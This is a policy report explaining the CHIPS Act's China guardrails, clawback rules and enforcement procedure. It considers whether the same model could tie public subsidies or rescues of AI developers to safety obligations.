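# CHIPS Act Guardrails and Clawbacks as a Model for Conditions on Public Support for AI Companies

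## What the CHIPS Act pays for and why it is compared with support for AI companies

Under the CHIPS and Science Act of 2022, the US government pays companies to make semiconductors in the United States. In return, the companies accept limits on what they may do in China and a few other countries. If a company breaks those limits, the government can demand all the money back. The right to take back money already paid is called a clawback. Attaching similar conditions to public support for artificial intelligence companies is one possible way to hold them to safety duties, if they come to rely on that support.

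### What the Act set up

The CHIPS Act put $50 billion into a CHIPS for America Fund. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Semiconductor Fabrication Facilities Funded by the CHIPS Act* (2026), Congress let the Secretary of Commerce use $39 billion of this, through fiscal year 2026, to pay companies that build or expand chip plants in the United States. Up to $6 billion of the $39 billion could be loans or loan guarantees. The other $11 billion supports semiconductor research and development through separate programs.

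The act also offers a tax credit, which originally returned 25% of what a company spent on a chip plant or a factory for chipmaking equipment. Congress raised the rate to 35% in 2025. The Internal Revenue Service runs the credit, separately from the Commerce Department's grants. Julia Pamilih, in a Harvard Kennedy School series on conditions in industrial policy, put the credit's estimated value under the old rate at $24 billion.

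The CHIPS Program Office, part of the Commerce Department's National Institute of Standards and Technology, handles the $39 billion. A promising applicant first signed a preliminary memorandum of terms. The department then examined the proposal more closely and negotiated a final contract. The federal funding under that contract is the award, and the company that gets it is the recipient. By the end of January 2025, the office had made awards of up to $30.7 billion to 19 companies for 40 projects, and two of those companies also got loans worth $5.5 billion. Twelve more companies had signed preliminary memoranda, but as of June 2026 public records showed no final award for any of them.

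An award covers only part of a project. Samsung's was about $4.7 billion, or 12.8% of its $37 billion planned investment in Texas. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick told senators in June 2025 that 4% or less would be more appropriate. TSMC and Micron brought their awards below 4% by promising to invest more.

The program is near its end as a source of new money. The last fiscal year for which Congress appropriated incentive funds ended on 30 September 2026, and the tax credit is open only to projects that begin construction before 31 December. Some CHIPS Act money is now intended for AI hardware. *US Chips Policy Gains In Intelligence* (Cytera, 2026) describes letters of intent worth $874 million that the Commerce Department announced in the summer of 2026, including up to $300 million for GlobalFoundries to develop optical data links and up to $245 million for Kepler to develop memory for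 AI systems. That money would go to suppliers of parts, materials and tools. For companies that train AI models, the Act matters mainly because Congress or an agency could copy its design.

### Why Congress attached security limits

Congress wrote the CHIPS Act after a chip shortage and with competition from China in mind. During the COVID-19 pandemic, car makers cancelled their chip orders. Demand for cars came back within months, and chipmakers could not switch their production lines back in time. The US share of world chipmaking capacity had also fallen from around 37% in 1990 to about 10% in 2022. Ebrahimi (2023), in *China CHIPS Act Guardrails*, adds that China's share of chip manufacturing rose from 3% in 2000 to 15% in 2020, and that a Chinese company, SMIC, had just announced chips only one generation behind the most advanced in commercial production.

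Subsidies alone could have made the China problem worse. If the government gives a chipmaker a billion dollars towards a plant in Arizona that it would have built anyway, the company has a billion dollars of its own free for a plant in China. Members of Congress who feared this insisted on two restrictions, which became known as the guardrails. One restricts the expansion of chip manufacturing in a country of concern (China, Russia, Iran, North Korea or another country that the Secretary of Commerce designates), and the other restricts joint research and technology licensing with certain foreign entities. *Frequently Asked Questions* (Sargent, Sutter and Singh, 2023), a guide to the Act for members of Congress, describes the purpose in much the same way. It also mentions a domestic concern that companies would spend the money on dividends or on buying back their own shares.

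There was also a political reason to put the limits in a grant contract rather than a general rule. Around the same time, Congress was considering a bill to screen American investment in China across many industries, including chips, pharmaceuticals and AI. Business groups fought the bill. Its supporters reduced it to a reporting requirement but still left it out of the CHIPS Act because they feared it would stop the whole package from passing. The guardrails met far less resistance. Ebrahimi attributes this to their binding only companies that chose to apply, which let each chipmaker decide whether the grant was worth the lost expansion in China. Intel asked for a flexible definition of older chips, and TSMC asked the department to consider its plant in Nanjing, but no chip manufacturer openly rejected the idea.

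Ebrahimi wrote in March 2023, six months before the Commerce Department published its final rule on the guardrails and a year and a half before it announced the first final award, so his evidence is about what companies said while they were hoping for money. It supports the view that a subsidy can get an industry to accept a rule it would otherwise fight, but it does not show whether companies then follow the rule.

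The department also used the money to pursue aims much less related to national security. Applicants asking for more than $150 million had to submit a plan for affordable child care for their workers, and recipients above the same threshold had to agree to share unexpectedly high returns with the government. An agency can evidently ask for conduct only loosely related to the product it is paying for, and someone who wanted to attach AI safety terms to a subsidy would cite that precedent.

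### Four ways to tie money to conduct

A government can tie money to conduct before, during or after payment, and it can also punish conduct regardless of any payment. *Protecting U.S. Taxpayers* (2023), a fact sheet from the Commerce Department's CHIPS for America program, contains an example of each.

- A condition for getting money applies before the government pays anything. An applicant for a chip plant award needed an offer of a state or local incentive, and without one it was not eligible.
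- A milestone payment stays with the government until the company reaches an agreed stage of its project. The CHIPS Program Office releases awards in instalments, tied to progress in areas such as capital spending and workforce development.
- A clawback reaches money that the company already has. If a recipient does not start or finish its project by the dates in the award, the office can recover the money progressively, up to the full amount.
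- A fine is a penalty, and its size need not match anything the government has paid. A company that knowingly gives false information to obtain an award risks penalties under the False Claims Act, a federal law against defrauding the government.

If a company fails an eligibility test or misses a milestone, the government can simply withhold the money. A clawback is harder to enforce because the government must recover money that the company may already have spent on buildings and machinery. Fines pose the same collection problem, but lawmakers can apply them to every company in an industry, while clawbacks bind only those that took public funds.

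Milestone payments alone cannot enforce the guardrails, because the limit on expansion abroad lasts ten years and a recipient may well collect its last instalment before then. After that, the government has nothing left to withhold, and its only remaining sanction under the contract is to ask for the money back. To do so, it needs a trigger, meaning a defined act or failure that entitles it to demand repayment. Opening a new production line in a prohibited place is a fairly concrete trigger. It is unclear whether AI safety offers one as concrete, and this is a large part of the difficulty in applying the model to AI companies.

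### AI developers, subsidies and rescues

An AI developer is a company that trains AI models and offers them to others. OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, and Anthropic, which makes Claude, are two of the best known. CoreWeave, a company that buys AI chips and rents out access to them, is a supplier to developers. A safety obligation is a duty on an AI developer meant to reduce harm from its models. It might have to let outside experts test a model before release, report serious incidents to a regulator, or protect the model's weights from theft. (The weights are the numbers a model learns in training, and a thief who has them can run a copy.)

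Public support for an AI company could be a subsidy or a rescue. A subsidy pays a company that could carry on without it to do something it would otherwise do less of or do elsewhere. CHIPS awards are subsidies. Samsung, for example, was solvent and was deciding where and when to build. A rescue gives public money or a public guarantee to a company that could not otherwise meet its obligations. A company in that position has much less choice, so the government can ask for more at the outset. But a threat to take the money back later has little force if the company cannot repay it.

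Loan guarantees fall between the two. The government promises to repay a lender if the borrower does not, which gives the borrower cheaper credit. The government need not pay anything at signing, so there is initially no payment to claw back. It pays only if the borrower defaults, when the borrower is least able to repay. A guarantee that begins as a subsidy to a healthy company can therefore become a rescue without any new decision by the government.

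### Why the comparison is live in late 2026

Remarks about a guarantee of this sort set off the argument about OpenAI. On 5 November 2025 Sarah Friar, the company's chief financial officer, spoke at a Wall Street Journal event about a government "backstop" for the financing of AI chips and data centers. The broadcaster KION quoted her as saying that a guarantee "can really drop the cost of the financing" and also let a company borrow more against each dollar of equity. She withdrew the remark the same evening, writing that OpenAI was not seeking a backstop for its infrastructure commitments and that the word had "muddied the point" (Quartz, *OpenAI walks back remarks about government support for its AI spending spree*). Senator Elizabeth Warren still wrote to the company that she was concerned it was "laying the groundwork for government guarantees", while Albergotti (2025), in *Why OpenAI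 won't need a government bailout*, thought the company was unlikely to need one. Friar had described cheaper borrowing for a company that was still raising money, which is closer to a subsidy than to a rescue.

In 2026 discussion shifted from guarantees to government ownership. The Financial Times reported that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, was floating a plan under which leading AI companies would each give 5% of their equity to American sovereign funds (as relayed by Moon, 2026, in *OpenAI reportedly wants all AI companies to give the US government*). When TIME asked President Trump about taking stakes in OpenAI and Anthropic, he answered, "I might. Maybe I could do that" (Stan, 2026, *Trump says the US might take a stake in OpenAI and Anthropic*). The government had already exchanged Intel's CHIPS award for shares. Altman's reported plan differs from an award because the companies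 would be giving equity to the government, and unless they also received public money, there would be nothing to claw back.

The stock market began to fall after the technology-heavy Nasdaq Composite reached a record on 6 October 2026. By 5 November, according to Reuters' *Gathering AI storm clouds doom tech stocks to darkest day* (2026), CoreWeave and Nebius, which rent out computing power for AI, had lost at least half their value, and the cost of insuring CoreWeave's debt against default was at a record. Investors were worried about higher interest rates, the return on AI spending and whether the Democrats' midterm victory would slow the building of data centers. The decline continued through the month, and on 4 December the Nasdaq fell another 2.4%, to 24,187. Xinhua's *U.S. stocks sink as AI sell-off deepens on OpenAI revenue worries* (2026) put OpenAI's annualized revenue at about $50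 billion, unchanged in two months and nearly 20% below the company's internal target for the quarter. But Anthropic's shares rose more than 4% to a new high on 4 December, according to *美股AI产业链，再遭抛售！* (2026), a market report in the Chinese newspaper 每日经济新闻.

Falling share prices and a missed revenue target are still some way from insolvency, and no report of a government rescue of an AI developer had appeared by 6 December 2026. Officials were playing down the need for one. In October, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent dismissed talk of "systemic" risk from the AI boom, according to Ruberry's *US Treasury Secretary Bessent dismisses AI bubble fears* (2026). On 2 November, Kevin Hassett, director of the White House National Economic Council, said that the industry had plenty of cash and that its stronger companies could buy or fund the weaker ones, as reported in *白宫高官给AI市场“灭火”* (2026) on the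 Chinese financial site 东方财富网. Opponents of a bailout were less sure that it would stay hypothetical. *RDP Calls for Closing the Door to Any Possibility of AI Bailout* (2026), published by the advocacy group Revolving Door Project and dated 20 November, urged Democrats to rule out public funds for the industry in advance.

If public money does come, it may not go first to an AI developer. The clearest signs of financial strain in the autumn were at companies that rent out computing power, and a duty to test models or report their failures has little effect on a company whose business is hardware. For a developer that does take public money, whether as a subsidy or in a rescue, the question is whether the government could use the CHIPS structure to write safety obligations into the contract, tell reliably when the company had broken one, and get the money back.

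## What recipients may not do abroad

Congress set out both guardrails in a few paragraphs of the U.S. Code's *Semiconductor incentives* and left the Commerce Department to define most of the terms. Under the statute, the Expansion Clawback limits expansion abroad, and the Technology Clawback limits joint research and licensing with foreign entities of concern, meaning people and organizations that the law treats as tied to a country of concern or as a security risk on other grounds.

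The definitions come from the Department of Commerce's *Preventing the Improper Use of CHIPS Act Funding* (2023). The department proposed the rule in March and received 27 comments, including some from chipmakers, trade associations, a union and a foreign government. It published the final rule in September and corrected one definition in December. The expansion ban had the same wording in June 2026, according to *Prohibition on certain expansion transactions* in the eCFR, the government's online edition of its regulations.

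Most of the argument over the rule was about what to count. Repaying a billion-dollar award is a severe penalty, and a company will accept that risk only if it can tell in advance which acts would trigger repayment. The government must also be able to detect those acts abroad.

### Who and what the expansion ban covers

The statute bars a recipient from any "significant transaction" that leads to a "material expansion" of its chipmaking capacity in a country of concern. The ban lasts ten years from the date of the award. The Treasury imposes a similar ban on companies that claim the chip tax credit, but those ten years start when the subsidized property enters service. A company that receives both an award and the credit can therefore be bound for more than ten years. One commenter asked for a single period, but the Department of Commerce replied in the final rule that Congress had fixed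 the term.

The ban also applies to the recipient's affiliated group, a concept Congress borrowed from tax law. The group generally consists of companies linked by at least 80% ownership of stock or voting power. Tax law normally excludes foreign corporations from such a group, but the CHIPS Act includes them, which matters for recipients with Korean or Taiwanese parent companies.

The department had proposed an ownership threshold of 50% but raised it to 80% after commenters pointed out that the proposal conflicted with the statute. As a result, a Chinese joint venture in which a recipient holds a 60% stake falls outside the group. The department said it could still reach such a company in two ways. Any deal between the recipient and the venture is a transaction by the recipient, so the ban covers it. General legal principles, such as the law of agency, could also make the recipient responsible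 for what the venture does.

Chip manufacturing, for this purpose, means producing wafers (the thin discs on which a factory builds chips), forming circuits on them, and packaging the finished chips. Making raw materials or chipmaking machines does not count. A recipient that only sells chemicals or tools can therefore open a factory in China without breaching the Expansion Clawback, according to a guidance page from the National Institute of Standards and Technology. The Technology Clawback still applies to such a recipient.

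The department measures a chip plant's capacity in wafer starts per year, the number of blank wafers that enter production annually. The required agreement, which a recipient signs no later than the date of its award, lists each plant the recipient already has in a country of concern and records its capacity. The department judges later growth against that figure.

A material expansion of one of these plants is an increase of more than 5% over the recorded capacity "due to the addition of a cleanroom, production line or other physical space". (A cleanroom is the dust-free hall where a factory makes chips.) Small additions over the ten years count together toward the 5%. Building a new plant of any size is a material expansion. Each required agreement also sets the size at which a transaction becomes "significant".

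### The exceptions for older chips

Some likely applicants already had plants in China, and stopping work there could have disrupted the supply of ordinary chips. Congress therefore made two exceptions to the ban, both limited to legacy chips.

For logic chips, which carry out calculations, legacy means the 28-nanometer generation or older. (Newer generations have smaller numbers and more tightly packed circuits.) Congress told the department to set comparable limits for other types of chip. Working memory, known as DRAM, qualifies only if its half-pitch, a measure of how closely its lines are spaced, is more than 18 nanometers. Flash memory, which keeps data when the power is off, must have fewer than 128 layers. Chips with newer, three-dimensional transistors do not qualify. Neither do chips that the department considers critical to national security, such as those designed for quantum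 computing or specially processed to resist radiation, even if they are made with an old process. At least every two years, the Secretary of Commerce must consider whether to add newer chips to the legacy category, so the exceptions can widen as technology advances.

One exception covers existing plants that make legacy chips. A plant loses the exception if it undergoes "significant renovations", which the department defines as adding cleanroom space, a production line or other space that together raise capacity to at least 10% above the recorded figure.

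The other exception lets a recipient expand or build a plant that makes legacy chips and "predominately serves the market" of a country of concern. The department reads this to mean that at least 85% of the plant's output, by value, goes into final products used in that market. A chip from a Chinese plant counts towards the 85% if it goes into a washing machine used in Shanghai, but not if the manufacturer ships that machine to Germany.

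A plant that makes advanced chips has neither exception. All it has is the 5% allowance.

### A worked example

Suppose a recipient owns a plant in China with a recorded capacity of 1,000,000 wafer starts a year. The company builds a new cleanroom, which adds 60,000. Later it replaces machines in its existing rooms with faster ones, which adds another 80,000.

| Stage | Actual capacity | Increase that counts | If the plant makes advanced chips | If the plant makes legacy chips |
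|---|---|---|---|---|
| Required agreement | 1,000,000 | None | Within the rule | Within the rule |
| New cleanroom adds 60,000 | 1,060,000 | 60,000 (6%) | Breach: more than 5% | Allowed: less than 10% |
| Better tools add 80,000 | 1,140,000 | 60,000 (6%) | No additional breach | Still allowed |

The cleanroom alone violates the rule at the advanced plant, assuming the deal is large enough to be significant under the plant's agreement. The plant could have added up to 50,000 wafer starts this way. The legacy plant's 6% increase is also a material expansion, but the exception for existing plants covers it because it is under 10%. The legacy plant ends up with 14% more capacity, and the company does not have to show where it sells the chips.

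The 80,000 from better tools does not count in either case because it does not come from added space or a new production line. If the company had only replaced machines and added no cleanroom space, even the advanced plant would have stayed within the rule. But suppose the 80,000 came from a new production line in an unused part of the old cleanroom. A new line counts even when the building stays the same size, so the total would be 140,000, or 14%. The legacy plant would then lose its protection as an existing plant and could keep the expansion only by meeting the 85% test.

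Some of the department's remarks suggest a stricter reading. Its impact analysis, largely carried over from the proposal, says upgrades are allowed "if overall production capacity is not increased". The guidance page gives the limits as 5% over ten years for any existing plant and 10% for legacy plants, without mentioning the cause of the growth. But the rule's definition covers only increases "due to" added space or lines, and the guidance states that the rule prevails if the two conflict. A recipient that had only bought faster machines would therefore have the stronger case.

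The capacity recorded for a plant can matter more than the 5% limit on its growth. The Semiconductor Industry Association (2023), which represents nearly all of the US chip industry by revenue, wanted the department to record what each plant was designed to produce, because most plants do not always run at full designed capacity and a company may have machines on order when it signs. The final rule starts from historical measurements, but if a company is still equipping, expanding or modernizing a plant when it signs, the Secretary may record the planned capacity or some lower figure. If the plant in the example had gone into the agreement at a planned 1,200,000 wafer starts, it could have grown by 200,000, four times the 5% allowance on the original figure, before any of the increase counted. Ebrahimi (2023), in *CHIPS China Guardrails*, an analysis written soon after the final rule, noted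 that this concession could let chipmakers raise production in China long after they received their awards, though he expected the department to examine such plans closely.

### Floor space instead of output

The March proposal counted added equipment as well as added space. All 140,000 extra wafer starts in the example would have counted, putting the advanced plant over its 5% limit and the legacy plant over its 10% limit. The department also proposed measuring capacity monthly, so a busy season could have looked like an expansion.

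The Semiconductor Industry Association objected that ordinary maintenance would eventually push a plant over the expansion limit. Machines wear out over ten years, replacements usually process wafers faster, and the older, slower models may no longer be on sale. Software improvements also raise output. The association asked the department to count only new cleanroom space or new production lines, arguing that this would also help the government because "physical expansions are easier to identify" than changes in output.

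The department largely agreed. It wrote that cleanroom space does not usually fluctuate or change with routine equipment upgrades, and that it is "substantially easier to monitor". A new building can show up in planning records and press reports, whereas a rise in wafer starts may reflect a new machine, better software or more orders. The department also switched from monthly to annual figures.

This choice leaves a gap in the ban. A recipient can raise production in China by any amount by using better tools in its existing rooms and lines. Wafer starts also don't measure what is on each wafer, so a plant could move to a newer generation of chips and produce far more computing power or memory from the same number of wafers. Only export controls, which are a separate set of rules, limit that kind of upgrade. Counting floor space also doesn't eliminate the need to measure output. Once a company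 adds a cleanroom, someone still has to work out how much of the plant's extra capacity came from it. This is simple when the company builds first and replaces its old machines later, as in the example, but much harder when it does both at once. The rule contains no formula for dividing the gain.

The department also dropped its proposed definition of a "significant transaction", which set a threshold of $100,000 for all of a company's relevant investments over the term combined. It had wanted a clear, numerical standard that would catch "even modest expansions". This threshold is simple to check, but nearly everything a chip plant buys would exceed it. The Semiconductor Industry Association noted that replacing one piece of equipment or upgrading a ventilation system would do so, and asked for a much higher threshold that combined only related purchases. The Information Technology Industry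 Council, whose members include TSMC, Intel and Samsung, also opposed the figure, according to Fierce Sensors' *US Commerce issues final national security guardrails on CHIPS incentives*.

The final rule sets no dollar threshold for the ban. The department pointed out that the statute leaves this to each required agreement, and it accepted that different recipients might need different thresholds. This makes the rule fairer to a company that spends billions on a single plant, but an outsider who has only the rule cannot tell how large a deal has to be before the ban applies.

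### The requests the department refused

The department would not raise the percentages. The Semiconductor Industry Association and SEMI, the trade association for chip equipment and materials, had asked for a 10% threshold for material expansion instead of 5%, according to the Korean business news service KED Global. South Korea's government warned in a comment against an "unreasonable burden" on companies investing in the United States, and it also wanted 10%, according to the Korean news agency Yonhap, as cited in the Taipei Times (2023). Korean companies had the most to lose because Samsung and SK Hynix, the two largest makers of memory chips, had a high proportion of their capacity in China, according to an industry analyst quoted in *"Guardrails" on CHIPS Act Funding to Restrict Investments in China*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think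 tank. For legacy plants, commenters wanted to raise the 10% limit to 15% or 25%.

The department answered that Congress had prohibited material expansion altogether and that larger allowances would undermine the ban. But its concession on equipment was probably worth more to the industry than the higher percentage would have been. If the department had allowed 10% growth and still counted equipment, an advanced plant could have grown by only a tenth in ten years, whereas the final rule doesn't limit growth through better tools.

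The Semiconductor Industry Association also challenged the legal basis for the 10% limit on renovations. It noted that the CHIPS Act exempts existing facilities for making legacy chips and never uses the phrase "significant renovations." The association argued that the department had narrowed an exemption that Congress wrote without limits, by setting a point at which an expanded plant no longer counts as an existing one. The department replied that the limit was needed to make sense of the statute's two exceptions together. Without it, a company could evade the ban on new plants by attaching a large extension to an old one. A legacy plant that grows by 10% or more can still qualify if it mainly serves the local market. The objection has some force as a reading of the text, but the department's answer explains why Congress would have written a separate exception with a market test.

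The industry's other main complaint was about the test of where chips end up. The department chose to look at the final user, which is harder to check than the place of delivery. Chipmakers sell to device manufacturers and distributors, who sell on to others, and the Semiconductor Industry Association called it "difficult, if not impossible" to follow each chip to its final user. The association wanted to count the place of delivery or, failing that, to lower the threshold from 85% to 70%. It said companies unsure of their figures would leave a margin for error, so an 85% threshold would work in practice like one of 90% to 100%. Others argued that "predominately" means no more than a majority, and one commenter wanted protection for companies that believed in good faith that they had met the test.

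The department refused all of this. A chip delivered to a factory in China may leave the country a week later inside a phone, so counting deliveries would miss the exports that worried the department. It feared that American money might indirectly help create a surplus of cheap legacy chips, which would drive American producers out of the market. It cited the Dodd-Frank Act for the 85% figure, because Congress used the same threshold in that 2010 financial regulation law to define "predominantly engaged". It acknowledged that companies might need new systems to trace their chips but said that they could develop them.

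The question of who has to produce the evidence helps explain why this decision differs from the one on floor space. To enforce the basic ban, the government must be able to detect an expansion that a company may not want to disclose. To use the market exception, a company must document its own case, so the difficult measurement is mostly left to the company that benefits. The government still has to judge whether the figures are right, and it will rarely know more about the supply chain than the company does.

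According to Ebrahimi, the department consistently conceded points in these decisions that would have cost companies a lot and gained little for security, and rejected requests that went against the purpose Congress had given the guardrails. It also had a practical reason to compromise, since chipmakers that disliked the terms could decline to apply.

### The December 2023 correction

The final rule contained a mistake. In September the department defined a material expansion as an increase in the capacity of "an existing facility" by more than 5% of the figure in the required agreement. A new factory is not an existing facility, so the definition, read literally, limited how much a recipient could expand an old plant in China but let it build a new one.

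Nobody seems to have intended to exempt new plants. The preface to the March proposal expressly mentioned new facilities, and its definition referred to "a facility", which could be old or new. The gap appeared when the Department of Commerce rewrote the definition around recorded capacity. In correcting it, the department said the wording had the "unintended effect" of suggesting that new plants were exempt. It also noted that some commenters had proposed language about new construction, so the industry had understood what the ban was for.

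The correction, published on 28 December 2023, limited the 5% test to existing plants and made "any construction of a new facility for semiconductor manufacturing" a material expansion in itself. The department made the change without seeking further public comment, which the law does not require for rules about grants. It had not yet made any final awards, so no recipient could have relied on the earlier wording. If the mistake had surfaced after companies signed their agreements, the department would have had to argue that they should repay billions of dollars for building something the written definition appeared to allow.

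### The ban on shared technology

Under the Technology Clawback, Congress required a recipient to repay its full award if it "knowingly engages in any joint research or technology licensing effort" with a foreign entity of concern. The work must relate to a technology or product that raises national security concerns, and the Secretary must have identified that technology to the recipient before the work began. Joint research is less tangible than construction because it leaves no new cleanroom to look for, and many of the duties that a government might place on an AI developer are similarly intangible.

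This ban lasts for the term of the award. The department first proposed ten years, to match the Expansion Clawback, but commenters noted that the statute sets different periods for the two. The department then left the term to each award's documents, since an award may run for more or less than ten years.

Forbidden partners include every company organized under the laws of China, Russia, Iran or North Korea, or with its main place of business there. Companies elsewhere are also covered if the government of one of those countries holds 25% or more of the votes, board seats or equity. The department added that stakes held by several such owners count together, so four Chinese companies with 7% each would be enough. The ban also covers the names on several US sanctions and export control lists. Individuals count only if they are citizens, nationals or residents of one of the four countries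 and are located in one of them. In the department's examples, an Iranian working in Russia is covered, but a Chinese national working lawfully in the United States or South Korea is not.

TSMC and the Korea Semiconductor Industry Association wanted to confine the ban to companies already on US export control lists, according to Ebrahimi. A published list would have been much easier to apply. The department declined because the categories came from the Act and it wanted the condition to cover more than export controls do. Recipients have operations outside the United States that export rules do not always cover. A recipient can therefore break the terms of its award by doing something that would be legal for a competitor without one. According to the guidance page, the restrictions may be tighter than an export license.

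The word "knowingly" gives companies some protection when partners conceal who owns them. The department defines it as knowing that something is so or is substantially certain to happen, or being aware of a high probability of it. The department can infer that awareness if a company consciously disregards what it knows or deliberately avoids finding out. An honest mistake after a proper check would not be a breach, but a company that avoids asking about a partner's shareholders cannot plead ignorance. The Expansion Clawback has no knowledge requirement. A company would know that it was building a chip plant, but it could misjudge where the plant's output will end up.

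The technologies in question come from two lists. The first is the list of chips critical to national security that also limits the legacy exceptions. It includes chips made from compound materials such as silicon carbide, chips that use light to carry data, and chips designed for extreme cold. Commenters objected that silicon carbide chips are common in commercial products and help cut carbon emissions. The department kept them because compound materials have advantages vital to many military systems, and because some countries of concern were trying to lead the industry. The second list covers electronics that the Export Administration Regulations control for reasons of national security or regional stability. The Secretary can add other technologies. Publication of the final rule served as the advance notice that Congress had required, so a recipient cannot later claim it was not told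 which technologies were sensitive.

Work already under way when the Secretary identified a technology as sensitive is exempt if the required agreement lists it. One commenter had warned that applicants might rush into new projects and present them as old ones. The listing requirement makes that harder. The department can also make ending an existing project a condition of the award.

The proposal would have caught a good deal of ordinary business, and most of the industry's successes came here. The final rule excludes:

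- patent licenses, including the cross-licenses by which chipmakers settle or avoid lawsuits;
- work on international technical standards;
- research and licensing within the same corporate family;
- warranty, service and customer support;
- sharing designs with an outside manufacturer or packaging company so that it can make or package a product;
- the implied permission to use a product that comes with buying it.

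The Semiconductor Industry Association argued that patents are published, so a Chinese company can read them with or without a license. The Commerce Department accepted this. Standards bodies were a harder case, because members exchange information in meetings and many of them are foreign entities of concern. The association argued that these bodies would not expel Chinese members to satisfy the US government, and that American companies would lose influence if they had to stay away. It could also cite the department's own Bureau of Industry and Security, which had called obstacles to American influence in standards work a national security threat.

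But the department did not exempt all work that involves public information. Commenters asked for exceptions for fundamental research and research based on published material, and the Korean association wanted one for open-source software. The department refused, reasoning that people who work together on public knowledge may produce something new that a foreign entity of concern would share in. It also refused to exempt collaboration between makers of chipmaking equipment and their suppliers of chemicals and materials, because this could help a country of concern produce advanced chips. The boundaries are hard to apply in some cases. Repairing a customer's machine is allowed, but improving the process that runs on it may not be, and the same engineers might do both on one visit.

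The part of the statute on expansion mentions the recipient's affiliated group, but the part on technology mentions only the recipient. The department at first proposed to apply the technology restrictions to affiliates too, and commenters objected that it had no authority to do so. Yet a ban on the recipient alone would be easy to avoid, because a parent company could have one subsidiary take the award and then carry out the forbidden research itself or through another subsidiary.

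The Technology Clawback itself applies only to the recipient, but under the final rule each required agreement must also include terms on related companies, meaning any company that controls the recipient, is controlled by it or shares a controlling owner with it. If a related company does something that would have been a breach by the recipient, the department may recover up to the full award or accept a lesser remedy, such as a mitigation agreement that reduces the security risk. For the recipient's own breach, the statute requires recovery of the full amount. Congress had not written the condition on related companies into the ban, so the department added it by contract, using its general power to make agreements "on such terms as the Secretary considers appropriate".

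## How a breach becomes a debt

A recipient owes its award back for a forbidden expansion in China only after the Commerce Department finds that the company has broken its agreement, or would break it by going ahead. Subpart C of the guardrails rule contains the procedure, which differs for the two guardrails.

### An expansion case, step by step

Under the Department of Commerce's rule, a recipient must notify the Secretary of any significant planned deal that may involve a material expansion, such as adding a production line to its plant in China. This applies even if the recipient is sure that one of the exceptions for legacy chips covers the deal. The notice identifies the parties and their owners, describes any other significant foreign involvement, such as financing, and gives the plant's current and planned chip types and capacity. A company that relies on the local-market exception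 must also document where the final products will end up. The chief executive, or an officer of similar rank, certifies that the notice is accurate and complete, and knowingly lying in it is a federal crime.

The department can reject a notice that is incomplete or appears misleading, ask for more information, or accept the notice and begin a review. It can also open a review on its own initiative or on a tip from an outsider. Once a review begins, the Secretary consults the Secretary of Defense and the Director of National Intelligence.

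The department then has 90 days to make an initial finding. If the finding goes against the company, the company has 14 days to ask for reconsideration and can send new information. The finding becomes final if the company does not ask; otherwise, the department must decide within 60 days of receiving the request. After a final finding against it, the company must drop the deal, and its chief executive has 45 days to certify in a signed letter that it has done so. The table shows the slowest route for a notice that the department accepts on 1 March 2027.

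| Step | Time allowed | Latest date |
|---|---|---|
| Commerce accepts the notice | | 1 March 2027 |
| Commerce makes an initial finding | 90 days | 30 May |
| The company asks for reconsideration | 14 days | 13 June |
| Commerce makes a final finding | 60 days | 12 August |
| The company certifies that it has dropped the deal | 45 days | 26 September |

That adds up to 209 days, or about seven months. A company that doesn't ask for reconsideration reaches the end in 149 days at most.

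A real case could take much longer. The department's deadlines pause when it asks the company for more information and resume only when it decides that the answer is sufficient. The rule does not limit how often the department can ask. Its deadlines also pause during a lapse in appropriations, when Congress has not passed the department's funding. The company's deadlines of 14 and 45 days keep running, but the company and the Secretary can extend or suspend them by written agreement, according to the guidance page from the National Institute of Standards and Technology.

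The department also excludes from the 90 days the time it spends checking whether a notice is complete. One commenter asked for a ten-day limit on that check, but the department refused because the files might be large. Under the U.S. Code, however, the 90 days run from receipt of the notice, not from its acceptance, so a company that had waited for months could argue that the department was late. The company might have trouble getting a court to hear that argument, because Congress exempted the Secretary's functions under the expansion provisions from the general law on judicial review of agency decisions. The exemption does not cover the Technology Clawback, which is in a separate paragraph of the Act.

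A recipient that gives notice, receives an adverse finding and drops the plan owes nothing. If it has already carried out the deal, the rule still requires it to stop, but as the rule is worded, stopping does not cancel the debt, and the company must repay unless the Secretary grants a waiver. Failing to give notice is not in itself a ground for full repayment under Subpart C, which ties recovery to the prohibited deal. A company that failed to give notice would have broken a duty under the Act, but if the deal turned out to be lawful, the department would have to look to the award contract for a remedy.

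### Waivable and mandatory repayment

A company that makes a prohibited expansion must by default repay the whole award, even if the plant exceeded its limit only slightly. But the Secretary can negotiate a mitigation agreement, which amends the required agreement to reduce the security risk. The company might, for example, promise to make only older chips on the new line. If it signs and follows the mitigation agreement, the Secretary can waive some or all of the repayment. If it later breaks that agreement, the Secretary can still recover the full award.

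Congress described this option only for a company "planning a significant transaction", but the department's rule extends it to a company that has already completed one. The department is otherwise strict, and its guidance rules out exemptions and special licenses.

A recipient has no duty to notify the department in advance about its own research or licensing, so a review of either begins on a tip or on the department's own initiative. The recipient then has three business days to answer questions, unless it asks for longer and the Secretary agrees in writing. The department has no deadline for its initial finding. The recipient again has 14 days to ask for reconsideration, and the final finding is due 45 days after the initial one, which leaves the department 31 days to reconsider if the recipient uses all 14.

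The recipient gets no time to undo the breach and cannot obtain a waiver. If the final finding goes against the recipient, the department must recover the full award. One commenter asked for a mitigation process like the one for expansion, but the department replied that the Act required full recovery. It allowed mitigation only for breaches by related companies.

The different remedies make some sense because a company can cancel a factory or change what it makes there, but it can't take back a process that its engineers have taught to a partner. Congress also made the Technology Clawback harder to trigger by requiring the recipient to act knowingly. The law firm Orrick, writing before the department proposed its rule, thought the clause required several deliberate acts and was not meant to catch unintentional ones (*CHIPS Act What Companies Need to Know* (2022)).

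The power to waive repayment lets the Secretary fit the remedy to the harm. If a company's new cleanroom adds 6% to a plant's capacity instead of 5%, the Secretary doesn't have to demand a billion dollars back and put an American factory at risk. The drawback is that the company knows the full penalty is negotiable, and it may have a half-built American plant as leverage.

Mandatory repayment removes that bargaining, but only after a final finding. Until then, under the rule, the Secretary "may" open a review and "may" make an initial finding, with no deadline for a decision. An official who thinks a billion dollars is too large a penalty for one licensing deal can leave the case open, which would probably attract less attention than a waiver because a waiver requires a signed agreement. The mandatory penalty may therefore be less certain in practice than the waivable one, even though it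 looks stricter in the Act.

### Interest and suspended payments

The award becomes a debt to the US government after a final finding, unless the Secretary waives recovery. The required agreement or the mitigation agreement sets the payment deadline. If the company misses it, the Secretary can try to collect the debt or refer the matter to the Justice Department. The government can also seek civil or criminal penalties where other laws allow them.

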